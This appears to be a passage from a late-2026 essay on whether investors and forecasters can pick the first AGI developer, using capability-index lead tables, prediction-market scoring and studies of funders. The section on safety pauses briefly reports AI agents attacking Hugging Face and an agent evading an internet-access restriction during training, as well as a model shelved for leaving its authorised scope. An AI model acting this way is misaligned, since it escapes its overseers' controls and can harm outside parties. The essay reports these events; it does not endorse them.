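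Suppose that Tallinn backed six AI labs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the front. He would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one success but only an 11 per cent chance of two or more. He has had two, DeepMind and Anthropic, which suggests some skill. But people write about Tallinn because he did well. If ten investors had each made six such bets, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one had two or more successes by luck alone.

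These figures are invented, and probably fewer than ten safety-minded investors were backing AI labs that early. Tallinn also had specific evidence about the Anthropic team. On balance, he and Moskovitz probably chose better than chance, partly because their interest in safety led them to meet the founders before most venture firms would take the company seriously. That advantage came from knowing a small community well when few others did, and it would be hard to repeat now that every large investor follows the field.

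### Anthropic and the four conditions

Anthropic's backers are the clearest example so far of investors identifying a likely winner early, though nobody has won yet. They invested when the company was worth around half a billion dollars, and their money made a real difference to it.

It is harder to say whether the backers gained influence, because they and the founders wanted much the same things in 2021, and influence shows only when people disagree. By November 2026 Moskovitz thought Anthropic should stop racing, but all he could do was issue a statement. Whatever influence the backers had in 2021 did not last in a form that could change a major decision. The founders have kept control, so the bet depends on the judgement of seven people. That is better protection than DeepMind's investors got, as long as the seven remain as careful as their backers believed them to be.

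The effect on the race is the most doubtful part. Anthropic probably improved safety research at the frontier, and it gave rivals some policies to copy. It also added a very strong competitor to an already fast-moving field, and competition led it to drop its pledge to stop even if others didn't. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends a lot on what the leading companies do in the next few years, and on whether the backers' new wealth arrives in time to help. Anthropic barred some holders of more than 0.5 per cent from selling for up to a year after the listing, so Tallinn may have to wait until late 2027 to spend much of his.

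## Who has led since 2023, and for how long

Anthropic had no product to test in 2021, so its first backers had to judge its people. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, outsiders have been able to compare the leading companies' models directly. If knowing who is ahead were enough to pick the winner, it should have been easiest to do so in these years.

### One score from many tests

A single benchmark is a poor record of the race, because within a year or two every leading model scores nearly full marks on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, more than fifty by Globaia's count. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty jointly from all the results.

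Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model with capability C should then score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent and one with a capability of 160 should score 88 per cent, so the benchmark separates them well. If the difficulty were 120, both would score above 99 per cent, and it would be hard to tell from their scores which was better.

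Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a 5-point gain corresponded to a rough doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, a one-point gain takes about 26 days.

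### Counting the changes of lead

GPT-4 led for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

That makes the race sound more open than it was. Seven or eight of the 17 changes were OpenAI passing one of its own models, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro in August 2025. Someone backing a company wouldn't have minded those at all. Grouping the record-setters by company, and dating each spell from the release of the model that began it, gives a calmer picture:

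| Company in front | Model that took the lead | From | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
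| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 86 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 67 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 22 (to 1 December) |

The table shows 11 changes of leader, all among the same three companies. OpenAI led on 80 per cent of days, Anthropic on 17 per cent and Google on 3 per cent. Only OpenAI has led for more than three months at a time.

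The number of changes in the lead depends on how one counts 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released strong models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat the previous record, but OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored slightly higher. Counting those as two more changes gives 13. Globaia, using a later version of Epoch's data, counts 12.

The last row is provisional. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, and the model scores 174 on Globaia's chart, a new record. But Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates OpenAI's next flagship to 17 November, and Google introduced its new top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, that month. If either overtook Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, Anthropic's latest spell in the lead was even shorter than the table shows, though the overall shares would barely change.

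GPT-4's first year, when it had little competition, also contributed a lot to OpenAI's 80 per cent. OpenAI's share is 73 per cent counting from the end of February 2024, and 68 per cent for 2026 alone, with Anthropic accounting for the rest.

### Betting that the leader stays ahead

The simplest forecast is that today's leader will still lead later. A backer who made that forecast every 1 January and 1 July, starting in July 2023, would have been right about who led six months later in three cases out of six, and about who led twelve months later in two out of five.

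Eleven forecasts are very few, and one close call affects the results. Fable 5 may not have really overtaken OpenAI's best model in June 2026, and if it didn't, the results improve to four right out of six and three out of five. Forecasts made on the first of every month from April 2023, and checked up to November 2026, were right 23 times out of 38 after six months and 18 out of 32 after twelve. These monthly forecasts overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 70 independent tests, but they were also only slightly better than a coin toss.

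Most of the correct forecasts were made while OpenAI was in front, when the six-month forecast was right 22 times out of 31. When Anthropic or Google was in front, it was right one time out of seven. Naming OpenAI every time would have done better than naming the current leader, with 28 right out of 38 after six months and 23 out of 32 after twelve.

That doesn't establish a rule, because the best fixed answer is easy to find in hindsight. In July 2023 a backer could have made a similar case for Google, which had more money and had invented the transformer. But the record does suggest that a new leader was a weak reason to switch. Anyone who switched to Anthropic when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead in June 2024 would have waited two years for Anthropic to lead again.

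Naming a short list of possible leaders worked much better than naming one. A backer who expected one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to be ahead would have been right on every date. Choosing only those three is partly hindsight, because a sensible list in mid-2023 might also have included Meta, Microsoft, Inflection and xAI. But even that list of about seven names would have contained every leader of the next three years. Traders in prediction markets, covered in the next section, tried to pick a single leader.

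### How large the leads were

First place often depended on differences too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had set a new record of 161 on Epoch AI's index, beating GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. A later edition of the index puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. Neither model had changed, but Epoch refits the whole index whenever it adds models or results, so old scores can move slightly.

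The uncertainty range for each of those two scores runs from about 158 to 170. The difference between them is probably less uncertain, because some of the error comes from misjudging how hard the benchmarks are, which would push both scores the same way. But a gap of 0.3 points, equal to about eight days of progress, is still far too small to show which model was ahead. If GPT-5.5 Pro stayed ahead until Anthropic passed it with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic's share of days in the lead up to 3 September falls from 17 per cent to 10.

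In September, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by about two points, or seven weeks of progress. Fable 5.2 then beat Astra by seven or eight points. At 14 points a year, that is more than six months of progress, which would be the largest gap between companies since GPT-4. But the pace may have changed. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, on Anthropic's version of the index. At that rate, the gap is about three months. The gap was also between a new model and a two-month-old one, which OpenAI replaced eight days later.

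So a realistic lead in 2026 is between zero and three months. With two projects, a lead of two months and the same standard deviation of 12 months, the bell-curve formula from earlier gives the leader a 55 per cent chance of finishing first if the finishing dates are independent, and 65 per cent if they have a correlation of 0.9. A lead of six months would raise these to 64 and 87 per cent. More rivals would lower all four probabilities.

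These sums treat a lead in test scores as a lead towards AGI. If AGI needs an ability that current benchmarks don't measure, the project with the best scores may not be the closest to AGI.

### Other rankings, and models nobody outside can test

On 4 September 2026, a day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second, with Astra four points above OpenAI's previous model. Five days later it raised that gain to six points and called the race a tie. Astra cost about 40 per cent as much per task, so OpenAI would have been well ahead in a ranking by value for money. Astra led Epoch's index outright.

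Which company ranks first depends heavily on the choice of tests. According to FutureSearch, agent tasks and coding together made up 58 per cent of one version of the Artificial Analysis index, which would lower the score of a company that was weaker in those areas. Even one testing firm's indexes can rank the same model differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third on the firm's general index in November and first on its index of coding agents, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

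Epoch's index has its own weaknesses. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, and a specialised model can score poorly even if it excels in its field. Developers can also train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Epoch runs some tests itself, which reduces the temptation to report only flattering results but can't remove the problem.

A bigger gap in the record is that companies don't release all their best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and let selected partners use it first. It scored 159.2 on Anthropic's version of the index, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The best released model at the start of that month, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.9 on Epoch's version. If the two scales are close, Anthropic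 had a better model than any on sale while the public rankings still had OpenAI in front. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April with a score of 161.3, and presumably had a working version some weeks earlier, so nobody outside the two companies could have known who was ahead that month.

Safeguards hide some of a model's ability even after its release. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone but offers Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions, only to approved organisations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5 independently. In Artificial Analysis's test of Fable 5, roughly 8 per cent of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Fable 5's score therefore partly measured how cautious Anthropic's filters were.

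METR got better information in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than Anthropic's published estimate, mainly because it included those newer models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A large funder might negotiate similar access to one company, but it would need access to all of them to rank them.

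### Did compute and money predict the leader?

In 2018 Andrej Karpathy thought OpenAI would struggle because Google had so much more money and computing power. A backer could have applied the same reasoning in 2023 by ranking the companies on budgets and chips and ignoring test scores.

xAI is a good test of computing power. By Epoch's estimate, it used about 500 trillion trillion arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. OpenAI used about 66 trillion trillion for GPT-5, released four weeks later. Grok 4 had more than seven times the computing and scored three points lower, 147 against 150. Epoch calls both estimates of computing speculative, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the comparison.

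xAI did not catch up soon afterwards either. When Grok 4 came out, it was roughly level with OpenAI's o3, which was then three months old. In April 2026, Epoch scored xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta at 149 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158, a gap equivalent to almost eight months.

Meta is a test of how far spending can take a lab. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and the company responded by building a new lab and offering very high pay to researchers at rival companies. A year later its new model, Muse Spark, scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, about three months behind the leader. By September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among all labs. That is a strong recovery, but Meta has never been first on Epoch's index.

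Google has led for only 39 days, although it had the strongest case on paper. FutureSearch puts its planned capital spending at about $205 billion, and the company designs its own chips. FutureSearch attributes the short lead to poor execution, citing departures of well-known researchers, trouble with agentic coding (in which a model writes and runs software largely on its own) and a decision to scrap and rebuild Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) describes a long gap at the top of Google's range before Gemini 4 arrived. Google can withstand such mistakes better than any other company, and it was near the front again by November.

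Money and computing power were useful for identifying the contenders, since every company that has led since 2023 either had billions of dollars to spend or could raise them. They were poor guides to how those contenders would rank, since the richest of the three leaders spent the least time in front. One reason may be that even a company that can afford a large training run doesn't know in advance which method will work.

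### DeepSeek and other fast followers

A fast follower is a project that reproduces the leader's results soon afterwards and at lower cost. DeepSeek became the best-known example when it released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had shown the first reasoning models four months earlier but had not published its method. DeepSeek published its method and the trained model, so others could build on them.

Open-weight models have stayed fairly close since then. In May 2026 Epoch put their average lag at about four months. Comparing release dates in Epoch's model table suggests a longer one for some of the best models of that spring:

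| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | When the frontier first passed that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.4 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.7 | August 2025 | 8½ months |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | 16 June 2026 | 152.7 | November 2025 | 7 months |

The estimated lag depends on the method, and an error of a point or two can change it by months. Epoch also warns of some evidence that open-weight developers train harder for the benchmarks, which would make the true gap larger. Tom's Hardware's estimate of up to nine months in late 2026 may therefore be consistent with Epoch's shorter one.

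Followers can also catch up with far less computing. Moonshot trained its January 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, with about 6 trillion trillion operations. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier, with little more than a hundredth of the computing. Followers can use methods that leaders have already shown to work, and some train their models on the leaders' outputs.

This does not make a fast follower likely to build AGI first. None of the open-weight developers has ever led the index, and copying is less help in taking the lead once there is nobody ahead to copy. But followers can limit how long the winner is alone. If the four-month figure still holds when someone builds AGI, a careful winner would have about four months before a project it had no influence over could do the same. Automated research could lengthen or shorten that time, as a later section explains.

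### When caution changes the order

In the summer and autumn of 2026, both leading companies slowed some of their work for safety reasons. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

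OpenAI paused some work again in September after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

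Pauses like these matter when leads are only a point or two. At 14 points a year, a lab that makes no progress for two weeks loses about half a point, more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 in June. Seven weeks without progress would have erased Astra's whole lead over Fable 5.1. The real loss is probably smaller, because a pause in one kind of training doesn't stop all progress. And when two rivals pause at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August, much of the loss cancels out.

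OpenAI might have kept first place if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra instead of shelving it, but only with an unusually large jump in score. It released no new Astra model between 3 September and 17 November, and Anthropic took the lead eight days before that gap ended. Six weeks of ordinary progress would have put an October model at about 169, well short of Fable 5.2's 174. The score that GPT-6.1 Astra would have received is unknown.

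Shelving a model also affects the ranking differently from pausing its training. OpenAI still had GPT-6.1 Astra and could learn from it, but the index only covers models that outsiders can test. A company will therefore look further behind than it is if it holds back a model it doesn't trust, and further ahead if it releases one too early. A safety-minded backer who followed the rankings could abandon a project for being as cautious as the backer had hoped.

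## How well forecasters and funders pick winners

A backer who distrusts the rankings could ask forecasters, who can consider factors that test scores leave out, such as money, chips, staff and how readily a company holds back a model it doesn't trust. The most direct attempt to forecast the winner is on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) opened in August 2025 and is due to close at the end of 2075.

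The forecasts that Metaculus showed in November 2025 and Metaculus showed the following June were:

| First to develop AGI | 21 November 2025 | 7 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | 35.2% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Anyone else | 25.6% | 18.9% |

Forecasters made Alphabet the favourite both times, though they gave it only one chance in three. Google has led Epoch's index on only 3 per cent of days since GPT-4 came out, so the forecasters presumably thought that its profits and its own chips would matter more in the end than its test scores.

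OpenAI's share hardly moved and Alphabet's fell by two points, so most of Anthropic's gain came from the share for everyone else, which fell by nearly seven. Some of the change may have come from new participants, since the number of forecasters rose from 61 to 78. The June figures predate the release of Claude Fable 5 two days later and the events of the autumn. By 26 October, 98 people had made a forecast. On related questions, Metaculus forecasters then gave an 87 per cent chance that a for-profit company would employ the group that first builds AGI, and an 11 per cent chance that the group would be part of a government project.

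Forecasters differ on the prospects of new AI labs. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), 24 forecasters gave a 51 per cent chance that two or more labs would reach the front within two years of being founded. FutureSearch thinks that if AGI arrives when the big companies expect it, one of them will build it. Of the new labs it studied, the one with the most computing power will probably have about a gigawatt by the end of 2028, a tenth of what OpenAI is building towards. Both forecasts could be right, because a lab can join the leaders without overtaking them.

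### Why these odds are weak evidence

One market on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency called mana, had a different favourite. On 24 November 2025, three days after the first set of Metaculus figures, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft together a 29 per cent chance, Google 24 per cent and Anthropic 12 per cent. In April, according to Manifold, the same market had OpenAI and Microsoft at 31 per cent. But The Information reported that two other Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind.

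The wording explains some of this. The first market counts OpenAI and Microsoft as one, and it is about who will reveal AGI publicly, which may not be whoever builds it first. If nobody has AGI by 2030, the winner is whoever has made the most progress, so the market is partly a bet on who will be ahead at the end of 2029.

The market is also tiny. By November 2025 people had traded 4,670 mana in it, or less than $50 at roughly 100 mana to the dollar. One enthusiast can move the price in a market that small, and other traders have little reason to correct it.

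Using play money may not make prediction markets much less accurate. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared real-money and play-money markets on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. But those markets had plenty of traders, who learned within days whether they were right. Traders in a market on AGI may have to wait years to find out.

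Long waits are a problem in real-money markets too. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that it isn't worth locking up money for ten years to correct a wrong price. Suppose a share that pays $1 if Alphabet wins costs 33 cents, and a well-informed trader is sure the true chance is 40 per cent. The trader's expected gain from buying it is 21 per cent. That is a very good return if AGI is a month away, but over ten years it comes to 1.9 per cent a year, and the trader might do better with a savings account. The price can therefore stay wrong even when some traders know it is wrong.

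Some markets also let one person's judgement decide the result. Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* had OpenAI in front at 32 per cent, but its creator promised to settle it by subjective judgement of the models, so traders had to predict that judgement as well as the race.

Real-money markets tend to avoid this by asking about announcements. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the exchange Kalshi requires a company to say officially and explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI might well not count. Announcements are easier to check than AGI itself, but *Forecasting AGI*, an essay on what such markets mean, argues that OpenAI might announce AGI to generate hype, so the odds of an announcement are probably higher than the odds of AGI itself.

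In May 2026, Manifold's *AI singularity props* gave xAI and OpenAI the same 14 per cent chance of announcing AGI before 2027, and Google DeepMind 12 per cent, although xAI's best models were well behind OpenAI's that spring. Even if these odds on announcements were reasonable, a backer could learn very little from them about who will build AGI.

### Scoring a forecast

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AGI, but some forecasts about AI competitions can now be checked. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) asked members of the public to forecast the result of a contest in which AI systems solve visual puzzles. The right answer was "another organization", which the crowd's final forecast put at 28 per cent, just behind OpenAI at 29. The forecast gave Google 17 per cent, Anthropic and xAI 9 each, DeepSeek 6 and Meta 3.

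The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score. For each answer, take the probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. Then add up the squares. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the score for putting everything on a wrong answer. Here the sum is

0.29² + 0.17² + 0.09² + 0.09² + 0.06² + 0.03² + (0.28 − 1)² ≈ 0.65

The crowd did better than the 0.86 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by giving all seven answers equal odds. Squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily, which is one reason an estimate of zero, like Musk's for OpenAI in 2018, is so risky.

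The crowd could probably have forecast much better by reading the contest rules. Entrants had to run their programs on limited hardware without internet access, and winners had to publish their code. OpenAI couldn't enter a model that ran in its own data centres, and it had little reason to give one away. A forecaster who put 60 per cent on "another organization" and divided the rest equally would have scored 0.19. The crowd seems to have favoured famous names, though only 23 people took part and some may not have updated old forecasts.

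If OpenAI had won, the same forecast would have scored 0.63, almost exactly what it scored when OpenAI lost, so this one result is hardly any evidence of whether the crowd could tell its two favourites apart. Judging that would take dozens of questions, preferably about different contests, because ten questions about the same leaderboard in the same year would mostly test the same guess.

### Markets on the best model

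There are more forecasts about which company will have the best model. Most of them rely on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Four of the forecasts can be scored, two of them only by working out the probable result from who led before and after:

| Forecast for | Made | Leader on that date | Chance given to the leader | Brier score |
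|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | Early January 2025 | Google, almost certainly | 36% | 0.55 |
| 22 May 2026 | 5 December 2025 | Anthropic, probably | 13% | 1.08 |
| 30 September 2025 | As the question closed | Google | 84% | 0.04 |
| 14 November 2025 | As the question closed | Google | 93% | 0.01 |

The year-ahead forecast comes from Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025) recorded its odds, which gave OpenAI 33 per cent, slightly less than Google. Google led Arena on 10 November 2025, according to Good Judgment Open, and again on 5 February 2026, so it was very likely first at the end of December as well. The forecast was good compared with equal odds on five answers, which would have scored 0.80.

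The forecast for May 2026 was much worse. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave Google a 52 per cent chance and OpenAI 20 per cent. But Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February* shows that Anthropic won Polymarket's market for the end of February, and CryptoSlate's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* (2026) still described Anthropic as the leader in mid-June. If Anthropic was also first on 22 May, the crowd would have done better by giving all six answers equal odds, for a score of 0.83.

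The two best scores in the table are the least impressive. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) gave Google a 93 per cent chance just before the question closed, when anyone could check the leaderboard. OpenAI had been first when the question opened in December 2024. In the September 2025 question, Good Judgment Open listed Google as the leader at the start, and Google was also first at the close. A backer needs to know the leader long before the deadline, and these two questions give conflicting evidence on whether early forecasts can identify it.

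The early forecasts also moved a lot with the latest release. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. In the month to 5 December, the crowd's forecast for the following May rose 6 points for Google and fell 8 for Anthropic, which probably led in May. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and by 19 January the forecast for November 2026 had moved 11 points towards OpenAI and 12 away from Google. A new model is evidence about a company, but the median lead on Epoch's index has lasted about seven weeks, so one release should hardly change anyone's view of who will lead ten months later.

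In February 2026, Good Judgment Open asked who would lead on 29 May. Its forecasters gave Anthropic a 34 per cent chance and Google, the leader at the time, 29.5 per cent. This may have been real foresight, but the figures come from the question's first day, when very few people could have made a forecast.

Markets on which company has the best AI model attract far more money than bets on AGI. People traded $22.5 million on the February 2026 market alone. But high volume doesn't guarantee that traders know much. In the October 2025 market, people traded $1.1 million on Microsoft and only $417,000 on Google, which won, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October*. Perhaps traders were betting against Microsoft to collect small, almost certain gains.

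In the market, "best" also means ranked first on Arena. Google ranked first on Arena at the end of September and October 2025, while OpenAI led Epoch's index throughout both months. A trader could therefore have predicted the market's winner correctly and been wrong about which company led the frontier by Epoch's measure.

### How much funders know in advance

Funders usually must choose long before anyone opens a prediction market. Researchers have checked far more choices by grant-makers and investors than forecasts of the AI race, and found that funders have a mixed record.

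The most encouraging evidence comes from medical research. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared the scores that panels of scientists had given the proposals with what the grants later produced. After allowing for the applicant's past publications, previous grants and institution, they found that grants scored one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents building on the work. The panels had therefore seen something in the proposals that was not reflected in the applicants' records.

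In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data for only the 102,740 grants that the panels had placed in the top 20 per cent. They chose this group because the hard choices are among these grants when there is money for perhaps one proposal in ten. The scores were nearly useless for telling the more productive grants from the less productive ones, since the more productive grant in a pair had the better score only slightly more than half the time.

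These findings are compatible. Luck averages out over 130,000 grants, so a researcher can detect even a very weak relationship, but it doesn't average out for a funder choosing between two proposals. Dropping the weaker proposals also removes the easiest comparisons, just as height would seem to matter less in basketball to someone who only watched professionals.

Venture capitalists also struggle to predict which of their investments will do best. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) compares the scores that partners at a successful venture capital firm gave companies when they first invested with how well those investments eventually did. The correlation was about 0.1, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would mean no relationship. If scores and outcomes both followed bell curves, the higher-rated of two companies would turn out better only 53 per cent of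 the time. Even this may overstate the partners' ability to predict success, because they could have given more help to the companies they liked best. But the firm had already turned down the companies it thought hopeless, so the correlation doesn't measure its skill at rejecting them.

Kerr and colleagues also looked at venture-backed companies more widely. More than half of the investments lost money, while about 6 per cent returned more than five times what investors put in and produced around half of the total returns. They conclude that investing in startups works like running experiments, because investors pay for a first stage and then stop funding the companies that disappoint. An investor can do well this way with little ability to pick winners at the start. But waiting for better evidence makes it harder to gain influence over an AGI project. By the time Anthropic had obviously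 succeeded, its shares were expensive and it didn't need anybody's help.

Experts may pick winners better in some fields than in others. *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2020) used records from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Experienced entrepreneurs, executives and investors read short descriptions of more than 500 ventures, with no information about the founders, and said which ones interested them. In research-heavy fields such as energy, medical devices and the life sciences, the ventures that attracted more interest were more likely to reach the market. In consumer products and software, the experts' interest did not predict which ventures would reach the market.

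A plausible reason is that an expert can judge from a page of text whether a battery could work, while an app's success depends on what millions of people like. An AI company's success depends partly on each. Someone who had read the scaling-law papers could tell in 2021 that the Anthropic team's plan was technically sound, but even OpenAI didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. Reaching the market is also much easier than beating every rival, so skill at predicting which companies will reach the market might not help much in predicting which one will win.

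In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) studied how small companies fared after the US Department of Energy chose which of them would get grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many got a grant. The last company to get a grant and the first to miss out should be very similar, so a difference in how they fare afterwards is probably due to the grant.

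A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, and led to more patents and revenue. A second grant of up to $1 million did little. Among companies on the same side of the cut-off, those the officials ranked higher were no more successful at raising venture capital. The small, early grants did a lot of good even though the officials had little idea which applicants were best. Howell attributes this to companies using the money to build prototypes, which let investors judge for themselves.

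In most of these studies, funders seem better at rejecting weak candidates than at ranking strong ones, though the studies measure success in different ways and none covers a race with only one winner. Rejecting weak candidates is of little use to an AGI backer in 2026, because everyone already knows who the serious contenders are. The backer still has to choose among Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and reviewers and investors have found that kind of choice hardest.

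### Langley and the Wright brothers

People who doubt that anyone can pick winners often tell the story of the first aeroplane. In 1898 the favourite was Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian, the leading scientific institution in the United States. In 1896 one of his unmanned, steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile, and a second had flown farther. Nobody else had done anything comparable. With war against Spain approaching, the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000.

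Langley enlarged the design that had worked. His assistant, Charles Manly, developed a petrol engine that produced about 52 horsepower and was exceptionally light for its time. They mounted the machine on top of a houseboat and launched it with a catapult. On 7 October 1903, with Manly aboard, it fell straight into the river. On 8 December it broke up as it left the catapult, and Manly nearly drowned.

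Nine days later, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew four times at Kill Devil Hills in North Carolina. Their first flight lasted 12 seconds, and their longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. They owned a bicycle shop and had spent less than $1,000, all of it their own money. Their engine had about 12 horsepower.

The brothers had started in 1899, when Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for reading material and received some of Langley's work, among other things. They decided that the unsolved problem was control. An aeroplane tips and turns, so a pilot needs a way to correct it and enough practice to do so by reflex. They designed wings that the pilot could twist and tested them on gliders. When the gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published figures, the brothers built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 miniature wings. They built an engine only after making hundreds of glides,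 perhaps a thousand, in the autumn of 1902.

Langley had worked in the opposite order. He had power and lift, but he relied on the machine to keep itself stable, and Manly had never flown anything before the launch. The frame was also too weak, because a structure that holds at quarter size can fail when scaled up. The models' success was misleading because they were small and carried no pilot, so their flights couldn't show whether the full-sized frame would hold or whether a pilot could control the machine. AI benchmarks could mislead in the same way.

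A few people could have judged the race better before it ended. Octave Chanute, an engineer who wrote to almost everyone working on flight, visited the Wright brothers' camp in 1901 and 1902 and saw how far they had got. Langley heard about their progress in late 1902 and asked to visit, but they put him off. As with Anthropic in 2021, the best evidence was available to someone who knew a small community well.

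The War Department drew the wrong lesson from its loss. When the Wrights offered it a working aeroplane in 1905, its board treated the offer as a request for development money and said it would consider only a machine already made practical at someone else's expense. The Army didn't sign a contract with them until 1908. Even who had won was disputed. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, made short hops in Langley's machine after it had been rebuilt and modified. The Smithsonian then displayed it as the first aeroplane "capable" of carrying a person in sustained flight, and didn't fully retract the claim until 1942.

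The story proves little about how often well-funded favourites lose, because people remember it for its surprising result. The Manhattan Project won its race with an enormous budget, and a small team could not have done the same. Backing self-funded enthusiasts would also have failed most of the time in the race to fly. Otto Lilienthal, the most experienced glider pilot of the 1890s, died after a crash in 1896, and Percy Pilcher, who was building a powered machine in Britain, died in 1899. To find out whether the favourite usually loses, someone would have to list all such races, including those people have forgotten because the favourite won.

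## Whether automated AI research would make a lead permanent

Unlike Langley's model aeroplanes, AI systems can help design their successors, because AI research is intellectual work. A project with better AI could therefore do research faster, get better AI still, and widen its lead over rivals whose AI helps them less. Even a small lead when this process started might then decide the race, and a backer would only need to know who was ahead at that point.

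Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known description of this process, *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month account of how AI research might become automated. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later, and within months they pushed those forecasts back further. The scenario is more useful here for its treatment of a lead than for its dates.

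### The leader in *AI 2027*

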